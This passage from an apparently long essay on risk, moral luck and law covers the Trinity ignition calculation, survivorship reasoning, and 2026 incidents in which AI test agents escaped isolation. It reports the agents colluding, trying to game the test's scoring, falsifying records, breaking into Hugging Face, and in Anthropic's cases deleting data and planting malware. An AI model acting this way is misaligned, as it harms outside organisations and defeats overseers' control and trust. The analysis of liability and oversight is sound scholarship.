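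Castle Bravo shows that scientists of this calibre could be badly wrong, even though they had spent longer on that calculation than on the Trinity one and knew more about fusion by then. Ord thinks that when everyone's life is at stake, we should require the chance of a major error to be below 1%, and he doubts that the wartime physicists could have met this standard.

The chance of an error in the calculation matters a lot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a calculation shows ignition to be impossible but has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, and that if it does, there is one chance in a thousand that the air will burn. The overall risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is about three times the limit in Buck's story. Making the calculation more precise won't reduce this risk much, but having other people check it for mistakes might.

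Comparing the two calculations is somewhat unfair to the wartime physicists. The designers of Castle Bravo were predicting a particular yield, so one wrong assumption in either direction would make the answer wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and they could freely overestimate the gains, so their conclusion could survive many errors that would have ruined a prediction.

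Exaggerating the known dangers, however, gives much weaker protection against leaving something out, and the two cases are most alike in this respect. The designers of Castle Bravo had treated lithium-7 as inert. The physicists studying atmospheric ignition considered the reactions that might matter, including some with hydrogen and with rarer forms of nitrogen, and dismissed most of them as too weak or too infrequent. If they had been as wrong about one of those as the Castle Bravo designers were about lithium-7, the margin of 1.6 would have offered little reassurance. The enormous gap between the temperature at which that margin was calculated and any temperature a bomb could reach was much better protection.

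Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen, but he thinks Castle Bravo shows that nature can contain deadly possibilities that outstanding scientists fail to anticipate. He mainly worries that advanced AI will uncover such possibilities much faster than people can learn to defend against them.

### Winning a gamble and finding out that there was none

We know the taxi passengers were lucky to land safely because the story gives us the odds. The survivors of Trinity were not lucky in this sense, because nothing about the weather or the bomb could have made the atmosphere burn that morning. The physicists would have survived ten thousand repetitions of the test, whereas a driver who jumped the canal ten thousand times would almost certainly be dead. Trinity is more like the case of the woman on the park bench who aims a gun loaded with a blank that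 she believes is a live round.

People who survive a risk need to know whether they were lucky or were never in danger. If they were lucky, they have good reason not to take the risk again, and otherwise they can stop worrying about it. They can't tell which from the outcome, because nobody is harmed in either case. We know that Trinity was not a narrow escape because other physicists later measured the reaction and redid the calculations.

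As with Bill's revolver, someone might object that the taxi's 1% is also just a measure of ignorance. But the cases still differ in practice, because the conditions that decide whether a car clears the gap vary from one jump to the next, while nitrogen always behaves the same way. What we learn about nitrogen therefore applies to every later test of a similar bomb.

### Whether it was wrong to test the bomb

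The verdicts on Trinity here concern only the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Someone might condemn the test for other reasons, such as its fallout or the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki that it led to.

In the fact-relative sense, taking that risk was not wrong, because there was no such risk. Unlike the verdict in the taxi case, this one doesn't depend on treating the future as a fact, because all the relevant facts about nitrogen were already fixed before the test.

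Whether the Trinity test was wrong in the belief-relative sense depends on whose beliefs we consider. Bethe was certain that the air would not ignite, so for him the test was not wrong on this ground. Bethe thought that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and that Compton still worried about the danger after the war. If Compton really believed there were three chances in a million of killing everyone, he was accepting about 7,000 deaths on average, given a world population of some 2.3 billion. He might have thought that a quick end to the war was worth this, but he would have needed an argument that also accounted for the loss of all future generations.

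The evidence-relative verdict is the most disputed. Defenders can point out that the physicists behaved nothing like Bill or the taxi driver. They noticed a danger that nobody outside the project had thought of, reported it to their superior and assigned some of their best people to study it. They were more like someone who checks the revolver for a bullet before pulling the trigger. Their evidence also concerned well-understood physics, in particular the electrical repulsion that keeps nuclei apart.

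This is a strong defence, and it probably succeeds for Bethe and those who had followed the calculations. If their evidence supported a risk of one in a billion, the expected death toll from the test was about two, far fewer than the number of people dying in the war every day. If it supported a risk of one in 100,000, the expected toll was about 23,000. Which figure is closer depends mostly on how much they should have trusted their own work.

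The defence doesn't show that the physicists had checked enough. Ord suggests that a "red team" could have looked for the strongest reasons not to proceed, and that a separate group could have worked on the problem independently. Both would have needed few resources compared with the rest of the project. The physicists resemble Zimmerman's doctor at the fork in the road, who may have been obliged to find out about the roadworks earlier. They could have been justified, given the evidence they had, in testing the bomb and still have been at fault for not getting more evidence.

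They could also have been wrong about what was at stake if they waited. Compton and Oppenheimer originally pressed on because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and a German explosion would have carried the same danger. This was a good reason in 1942, but Germany surrendered two months before Trinity. By then, waiting for further checks would have set back the war against Japan, which was serious, but it would no longer have left Hitler to decide whether to take the risk.

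The physicist Percy Bridgman made a more sweeping objection in 1946, when the navy was about to explode an atomic bomb under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote to Bethe that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". Taken literally, his objection would forbid almost everything, because no argument can reduce the chance of an unknown disaster to zero. It is more persuasive as a demand that those who take such risks convince people outside their own group.

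### What survival shows about the size of a risk

Trinity did provide some evidence of its own. If the doubt is about whether a law of nature makes all bombs of a certain kind ignite the air or none of them, a single safe test shows that none will. It doesn't show this for much larger bombs, and Wiescher and Langanke report that the concern persisted throughout the testing programme as the bombs grew from Trinity's 20 kilotons to many megatons.

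A safe result proves much less if each attempt carries a separate chance of disaster. Suppose a government plans a series of dangerous tests, and its evidence makes it equally likely that the chance of catastrophe in each test is 20% or 1%. Before the first test, the estimated risk is the average of the two, 10.5%.

We can picture this as 2,000 worlds. In 1,000 of them the danger is 20%, so 800 survive the first test. In the other 1,000 the danger is 1%, so 990 survive. Of the 1,790 surviving worlds, 800, or about 45%, are the more dangerous kind. So after one safe test, the probability that the danger is 20% falls only from 50% to about 45%, and the average estimated risk of the next test falls from 10.5% to about 9.5%.

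| Safe tests so far | Probability that the danger is 20% | Average estimate for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 45% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 1.4% | 1.3% |

An official who says after the first safe test that the critics were wrong is therefore making a mistake. Even people who were sure the danger was 20% expected the test to go well, since four out of five such tests would. A long run of safe tests would be good evidence against the critics, but if the danger really was 20% per test, the chance of surviving ten tests would be only about 11%.

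A catastrophe would have been far more informative. It would happen in 200 of the more dangerous worlds and only 10 of the others, so anyone who saw one could be about 95% confident that the danger was 20%.

### When nobody is left to record a failure

If the catastrophe kills everyone, nobody in the 210 worlds that fail the first test will be left to draw that conclusion. In every world where someone can look back, the record shows that all the tests were safe, whether the danger was 20% or 1%.

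Some writers on catastrophic risk conclude that a record of survival is even weaker evidence than the table suggests. In the strongest version of the argument, it is no evidence at all, because survivors were bound to find that they had survived, so this gives them no reason to favour either possibility. On this view, they should keep their estimate at 10.5% even after twenty safe tests.

Other philosophers reject this step. They point out that the safer worlds still have more survivors, 990 for every 800, and that someone who doesn't know which kind of world she lives in should take this into account. If she does, she gets the figures in the table again. The philosopher John Leslie has a well-known example in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but he can still reasonably suspect that they missed on purpose.

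A defender of the selection argument can answer that there is only one actual world, and that counting imaginary survivors assumes what has to be shown. The dispute remains open, but it makes little difference after a single safe test, when the two sides put the probability of the greater danger at 45% and 50%. After ten safe tests they would put it at 11% and 50%, so the disagreement matters most to people who rely on a long record of survival.

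The same selection affects the record of calculations. The designers of Castle Bravo could discover their mistake because nearly everyone lived through it, and American weapon designers later made lithium-7 the main ingredient of their fuel. If the wartime physicists had been wrong about nitrogen, nobody would have been left to record the error. Calculations on which everyone's survival depended will therefore always seem to have been correct. To find out how often such calculations go wrong, we have to look at similar ones whose failure people could survive, so Ord has good reason to judge the ignition work partly by Castle Bravo.

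## The AI break-ins of 2026: how law answers danger that did not become disaster

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies disclosed safety failures that people survived and could study afterwards. Companies that build advanced AI models test how well each model can attack computer systems, to learn what safeguards it needs before release. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and by September had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

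Nobody has reported an injury from any of these incidents, but they did some damage. They also raised the question of what the companies should be held responsible for when the worst possible outcome did not happen.

### What happened and what it cost

OpenAI meant to keep each running copy of a model, called an agent, cut off from the internet and from the other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages anyway and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they were trying to get past a check that its scoring program didn't perform, so the effort didn't improve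 their scores.

The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. The agents obtained some private data and login details, and copied private test material into a public dataset. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had opened five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing material. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written before the company knew who was behind the attack, describes how staff rebuilt the affected machines, replaced login details and called in outside investigators. The company found no sign that the intruders had tampered with the public models that other people download. Such tampering might have spread the damage much further.

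OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and OpenAI restarted the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July failure didn't know about the exchange of messages or grasp what it meant. Their position was a little like Jill's with the unread leaflet in her desk drawer, except that some of their colleagues had seen what the agents were doing.

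Anthropic's instructions told the models that the tests had no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, called this the most serious of the three cases known at the time, because the model had reached several hundred rows of live data. In September, a fuller assessment by Anthropic added that the model had deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public repository for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. The fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

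In the remaining case, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Researchers at Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the record. It usually continued the attack, so they think it may have stopped by luck.

The first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, like Joe asleep in front of Bill's revolver. But they had suffered something Joe had not, because someone else's software had been inside their systems.

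In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September, after studying the records in more detail, it had concluded that the models acted recklessly and read the evidence about their surroundings in a biased way. It changed its view mainly because it had learned more about how the models came to act as they did, and the size of the damage had little to do with it.

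### What California accuses OpenAI of

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company endangered the public by using a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran such tests under strict control.

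Bonta relies on two broad laws that are much older than these models. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither requires the state to prove that a particular person lost something, although private individuals who sue under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property.

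The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and much of it concerns what OpenAI knew beforehand. It says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on any of this yet, and OpenAI disputes part of it. The complaint says OpenAI learned that it had lost control when Hugging Face told it about the attack, whereas OpenAI's report says its own monitoring alerted it on 19 July and it then notified Hugging Face.

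An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). The spokesperson added that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office.

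Other labs had similar incidents, but American courts don't treat common practice as a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios. Few tugs carried them at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Bonta doesn't allege negligence, but the same reasoning would weaken OpenAI's reply to the charge that it endangered people. It matters less to the charge that OpenAI misled them, which depends on what the company told the public.

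The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000, about what METR estimates its investigators used in free AI model credits. A court could, for example, count every misleading statement as a separate violation, which would make the total much larger. Still, the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

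An order of this kind is aimed at the future, so a judge can make one before the feared disaster happens. Four days earlier, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups had sought a far broader order when it sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

### Why negligence claims need damage

If the people whom OpenAI allegedly endangered had sued for negligence instead, they would normally have had to show that OpenAI owed them a duty of care, breached it by acting unreasonably, and so caused them actual damage. Courts judge the breach by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time, but they judge the damage by what actually happened. A woman who crossed the road a minute after Arnold drove through his red light therefore has no negligence claim against him, however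 drunk he was, because he caused her no damage.

British judges applied the rule strictly in *Rothwell v Chemical & Insulating Co* (2007). Employers had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, which left harmless scars on the lining of their lungs. The scars showed that the men had inhaled enough asbestos to face a higher risk of fatal disease, and some of them were very anxious about it. The House of Lords held that neither the scars, the risk nor the anxiety amounted to damage, and that the three did not amount to damage together either. (The Scottish Parliament disagreed, and passed a law in 2009 that lets people in Scotland claim for such scars.)

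The US Supreme Court drew a similar line in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), though it was applying a different rule, on who may sue in federal court. A credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible terrorists. The court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their files to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their files had stayed in the agency's records and the risk that somebody might see the false label was not enough.

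Under these rules, Hugging Face would be in a much better position to sue than the public, because it had intruders in its systems and had to pay for repairs. However, American courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses. A hospital that the agents could have attacked but didn't would have no claim.

The usual defence of the rule is that people who have lost nothing need no compensation. A second defence is that a careless driver endangers hundreds of people on an ordinary journey, and courts could not hear all their claims or work out how much danger each person was in. If claimants must show damage, there are far fewer cases, and courts at least have a definite loss to measure.

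Economists would add that waiting for harm before making a company pay need not weaken deterrence. Suppose a company's carelessness creates a 1% chance of a $10 million loss. If it must pay in full whenever the loss occurs, its expected bill is $100,000, equal to the expected harm. A sensible company would pay for any precaution that removes the risk for less than that. Charging it for the risk and again for the harm would make it spend too much on safety. But this argument assumes that victims notice the harm, can prove who caused it and can collect the money.

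Adar and Perry, who hold that imposing an unreasonable risk wrongs people whatever the outcome, can point out that courts already grant remedies for wrongs that cause no loss. Someone who walks across another person's field without permission is trespassing even if she leaves no mark, and the owner can get a token sum or an order keeping the trespasser out. So the absence of a loss may justify denying a claimant compensation, but it doesn't justify denying her any claim at all. If courts dropped the harm requirement, people exposed to an unreasonable risk could ask for a declaration that the company had wronged them, an order requiring it to stop, or perhaps the money it had saved by skipping a precaution.

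This is a good reply to the argument about compensation but a weaker one to the argument about cost. The boundary of a field is easy to find, and a trespasser usually wrongs one owner, whereas on Bonta's account OpenAI endangered anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. Paying a million people even a token $100 each would take $100 million, without anyone having determined how large the risk to each person was. A legislature might therefore prefer to let one public official sue on everyone's behalf, as California has done.

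### Reckless endangerment, attempts and Lewis's lottery

Criminal courts don't need to wait for damage, because punishment isn't meant to repair a loss. They can convict people of trying to cause harm or, as a separate crime, of carelessly risking it. An attempt normally requires intent to commit the full crime. Bill wanted a thrill and did not intend to kill Joe, so he isn't guilty of attempted murder. Under New York law he would most likely be guilty of reckless endangerment, which carries up to seven years in prison when the risk of death is grave and the offender shows depraved indifference to human life. If Joe died, the same conduct could count as murder, which carries fifteen years to life.

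Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, courts must presume both recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a firearm at another person, whether or not the one pointing it believed it was loaded. This is useful in such cases because a court doesn't have to ask first where the bullet was or whether the world is deterministic.

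Most legal systems also punish attempts more lightly than completed crimes. In California, an attempt usually carries half the sentence for the completed crime. The Model Penal Code, by contrast, generally grades an attempt as seriously as the crime itself, except for the gravest offences.

The difference is hard to justify if two people tried equally hard and one of them happened to miss. The American philosopher David Lewis proposed an unusual defence in "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989). Suppose courts made everyone convicted of trying to kill someone draw a straw. People who drew a short straw would serve a long sentence, and the rest a short one. Two equally guilty people could receive very different sentences, but both would have faced the same risk of the long one, and in that sense the court would have punished them equally.

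Lewis argued that existing practice works like this lottery, except that the crime itself serves as the draw. Suppose killing someone brings 20 years in prison, and trying and failing to kill someone brings 8.

| Chance that the attempt kills | Sentence if the victim dies | Sentence if the victim lives | Average sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 years | 8 years | 9.2 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 8 years | 14 years |
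| 90% | 20 years | 8 years | 18.8 years |

Everyone who creates the same danger faces the same average sentence, and creating more danger brings a longer one. The court doesn't have to estimate the danger, because the offender's odds of getting the long sentence match the victim's odds of dying. Lewis did not claim to know that such a lottery is just, but he argued that people who accept the hidden lottery need a reason to object to an open one.

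Many people would object to the open lottery. Lotteries seem fair when there isn't enough of something to go round, such as a single kidney for two patients, but a court sentencing two equally guilty people faces no such shortage and could give both 14 years. A defender of Lewis could say that equal chances are a kind of equality too, but that is little comfort to the person who serves 12 years more than someone who did exactly the same thing.

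Lewis's account also fits poorly with what courts tell the people they sentence. A judge convicts a murderer of a graver crime than attempted murder and doesn't describe his longer sentence as the result of a lottery. Most people take that sentence to express a harsher judgement of what he did. If that judgement is mistaken, the lottery may justify the sentence but not the reason people give for it. The lottery also depends on things that have nothing to do with guilt, such as how close the victim was to a good hospital.

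Lewis's lottery fits careless companies quite well, however. Anthropic was lucky that its research model stopped its attack, since the model continued in most of the reruns. But prosecuting anyone for these break-ins is harder than prosecuting someone for a shooting. The models can't be defendants, and computer-crime laws mostly punish people who deliberately enter a system without permission. No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic directed the models to their real targets.

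### Penalties for breaking a safety rule

Legislatures can avoid many of these problems by telling companies exactly what to do and fining them if they don't. Speed limits work this way. The police don't have to show that a driver endangered anybody, and a driver can't escape the fine by pointing out that the road was empty.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies this approach to companies whose AI models take the most computing power to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in certain listed ways, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority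 within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A violation can cost a company above the revenue threshold up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53, but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature originally passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. It would have been an almost purely ex ante rule, because a company could have broken it by releasing a model that never hurt anyone.

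Even under SB 53, outcomes sometimes matter. A loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face doesn't qualify on that ground. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring can also count, even if nobody is hurt, provided that it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The attack might qualify on this second ground, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined.

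Duties like these are easy to enforce but don't guarantee much safety. A company can meet the planning requirement by writing an undemanding plan and following it, while even a company that takes excellent care breaks the law if it files a report on the sixteenth day.

### Weil's proposal: paying for the catastrophe in advance

The economic case for waiting until harm occurs fails for the largest risks. After an extinction, there would be no claimants, courts or company to pay damages. A smaller disaster could still cost far more than the company responsible owns. A company concerned only with its legal liability therefore has too little reason to prevent such events.

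Courts sometimes award *punitive damages*, a sum added to compensation to punish and deter. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed letting courts award them when an AI system causes a smaller harm that reveals a risk too big to insure or compensate. The company would then pay for the uninsurable risk through the cases that reach court.

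Suppose a company is about to release a system that has a 1% chance of causing a break-in costing $100 million and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, roughly the value US agencies use, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion.

| | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 1 in 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
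| Catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 trillion | $10 million |

The expected loss is $11 million, but for simplicity suppose the company expects to pay only for the break-in, which costs it $1 million on average. A $3 million safeguard that halved both risks would prevent $5.5 million of expected harm, which is more than it costs. But it would save the company only $500,000, so the company won't buy it.

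Under Weil's proposal, a court hearing a case about the break-in would award $100 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages. The company's expected bill would rise to 1% of $1.1 billion, or $11 million, which matches the full expected loss. The safeguard would now save the company $5.5 million, so the company would have good reason to pay for it.

The punitive award depends heavily on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. The award should be $10 billion if that probability is one in 100,000, and $100 million if it is one in ten million. AI experts' estimates differ by more than this factor of 100. Jurors would also estimate the danger just after hearing about a frightening incident, when hindsight is likely to inflate their figure. Weil can fairly answer that leaving the catastrophe out of the calculation treats its probability as zero, which is probably a worse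 estimate.

American constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is ten times the compensation. In 2007 the court ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case. Weil's award covers possible harm to a million such people, none of whom has been hurt. A 1993 decision offers some support for such an award. The court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much greater harm, but the harm it considered was to the scheme's intended victims. Weil also wants companies to carry more insurance for more dangerous models, which a legislature could require without relying on juries.

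Another difficulty is that a company might prevent embarrassing break-ins without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil would therefore make the award larger when the precautions that would have stopped the incident would also have reduced the greater risk. But some catastrophes might come with no smaller incident beforehand, and under the proposal no one would ever pay for those.

Large awards could also discourage companies from disclosing incidents. Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old records, and the organisations it first reached did not know that anything had happened. If telling them had exposed it to a billion-dollar claim, it might have searched less thoroughly. Similarly, METR's investigators admit they knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, although they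 stand by their conclusions. Heavy penalties for concealment, or lower awards against companies that come forward, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

The proposal is also a lottery much like Lewis's. If a hundred companies release the system in the example, about one will have the break-in and pay $1.1 billion, while the others pay nothing for taking the same risk. This is fine for deterrence, because each company can work out its expected bill in advance, but it is harder to defend as giving each company what it deserves.

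The attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of case Weil has in mind, and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". But California has not asked for punitive damages. It wants to end a danger and punish particular violations, and a court can do both without putting a dollar value on a catastrophe.

### What these rules show about morality

Negligence law offers no remedy for risks that cause no harm, but this doesn't show that such risks are only minor wrongs. The harm requirement makes sense as a way of deciding who should get money and which disputes are worth a trial, and it would make just as much sense if every unreasonable risk were a serious wrong. The same legal systems convict drunk drivers who get home safely, and a Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui without proof that he had injured anyone.

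Lighter sentences for attempts are better evidence that people think results matter morally, but they have other explanations too. A gunman who has missed once has more reason to walk away if a second shot could double his sentence. Legislators may also share the outcome bias that psychologists find in nearly everyone else. Liability without harm also doesn't prove that a company did anything morally wrong. A fine for a late report protects a system that gives the state early warning. Weil's punitive damages could fall on a fairly careful company, because he sets the amount to influence future decisions, not to measure guilt.

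Courts judge negligence by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available, and recklessness by whether the defendant ignored a serious risk she knew about. In both, the outcome matters mainly later, when the court decides who can sue, which offence applies or how much the defendant must pay. These tests closely resemble the evidence-relative and belief-relative senses of "wrong". An objectivist such as Graham could still reply that the tests are for guiding conduct and assigning blame, and don't settle what makes an act wrong.

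By that standard, the charge of recklessness depends less on the five datasets at Hugging Face than on what people at OpenAI knew when they restarted the tests in July. Bonta's office says OpenAI has answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages, so it may take a court case to establish what those people knew.

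## AI developers who take the risk and see no catastrophe

California's lawyers still have to find out what people at OpenAI knew in July. Finding out what people in the industry think about the wider danger is much easier, because many of them have said publicly that the technology they are building might kill everyone.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after about three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that Coxon accused the two companies of caring more about beating each other than about safety. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

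Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than people (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). His estimate concerns such future systems. He called the risk from current models low (Maxwell, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, 2026).

Other insiders have given similar figures. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several, including 10% to 20% from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, though that needn't mean extinction. In November 2025, shortly before he started work at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire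 future.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

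### Sceptics who think the danger negligible

The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but doubts they know anything the rest of us don't. He thinks Hubinger's figure has no basis. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause our extinction, Coxon pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, and Ball says he could have made up that story himself. He also cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the attack on poor security at OpenAI and says people there could have switched the model off at any time.

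Ball would rather see laws against fraud, deepfakes and other harms AI is already causing. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and that the public wrongly assumes the people who make the technology know best.

Other sceptics question the extinction story itself. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, says he has never seen a careful account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects an AI that powerful to be intelligent enough to value humanity, and thinks people could use other AIs to fight it if it didn't. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) objects that the "intelligence explosion", in which machines redesign themselves faster and faster, had gone sixty years without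 empirical support.

These objections vary in strength. Ball is right that outsiders can learn very little from a bare number. But people sometimes have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, as the physicists at Los Alamos did, and going ahead without an estimate is no more rigorous. Franzen's hope conflicts with the common view among AI safety researchers that an extremely intelligent system can have almost any goal. AI has begun to speed up AI research, as Axios notes, but this is still far from an intelligence explosion.

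Marcus doubts that *everyone* would die. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, made a weaker claim that is harder to dismiss. He expects people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence they build without better alignment, and says most people could then die.

### Four developers in a world that survives

Suppose that decades pass, companies build superintelligence, and no catastrophe occurs. We can imagine four developers who helped build it. "Grave risk" here means a 10% chance of killing everyone. For now, we assume that none of the four has any justification beyond selling a useful product.

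| Developer | Fact-relative | Evidence-relative | Belief-relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed in a grave risk, on good evidence | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Believed in a grave risk, on poor evidence | Not wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| Dismissed good evidence of a grave risk | Not wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |
| Reasonably thought it safe | Not wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |

The developer who believed in the risk on good evidence is like Bill with his revolver. The one who believed in it on poor evidence is more like a man who aims an obvious toy gun at a stranger, convinced it is real. The one who dismissed the evidence is like the taxi driver who is certain of landing. Only the developer in the last row took ordinary care and got an ordinary result.

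Here too, the outcome changes only the fact-relative verdict, and it does so for all four developers alike, so survival can't help us tell the careful one from the others. (As with the revolver, someone who counts objective chances among the facts would first want to know whether a disaster was ever really possible.)

The developer that dismissed the evidence is the hardest to blame fairly. If its leaders ignored the warnings because heeding them would have cost money, most people would blame them heavily. Zimmerman would do so only if the leaders had earlier done something they believed was wrong, such as cancelling a safety study they knew they ought to run.

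People in real companies also hold different beliefs, as Compton and Bethe did before the Trinity test. Hubinger's 10% is his own estimate, not Anthropic's. A belief-relative charge against a company should therefore concern what the people who made the decision believed.

### "If you think it could kill everyone, don't build it"

Many people who heard about Hubinger's estimate had the same reaction. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* puts it in a headline, and the computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was similarly appalled. The argument has two premises:

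1. The developer believes that building the system carries a 10% chance of killing everyone.
2. If that belief were true, building the system would be wrong.
3. So building the system is wrong in the belief-relative sense.

A sceptic who says that the real chance of catastrophe is close to zero hasn't contradicted either premise. Marcus, for example, rejects the extinction scenario but finds it terrifying that people at these companies have talked themselves into continuing work they consider so dangerous. If he is right about the facts, the developers are like the woman in the park whose gun held a blank. We would still want to know why she pulled the trigger, even though her victim was safe.

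Some critics reject the first premise and suspect that the warnings are advertising. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and warning that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt. If the critics were right, the charge of recklessness would fail, but the companies would be deceiving the public about whether everyone might die.

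Being uncertain about a danger is not a reason to treat it as small. A developer could say that we shouldn't take "10%" literally, and according to Axios, such a figure can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. But a taxi driver who has no idea whether the car will clear the gap has no better excuse for jumping than one who puts the risk at 1%.

Developers can escape the belief-relative charge, but not the evidence-relative one, by not believing in the danger. The belief view has the same weakness. If we judged companies only by the belief-relative charge, we would be hardest on those whose staff speak as openly as Hubinger did, and we would give the others a reason not to look for danger.

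The remaining reply to the charge is to reject its second premise and argue that building the system could be right even if the risk were real. Whether it would be right depends on how much risk a developer may impose on others, and for what purpose.

### Häggström's case: consent, the Faust parameter and accumulation

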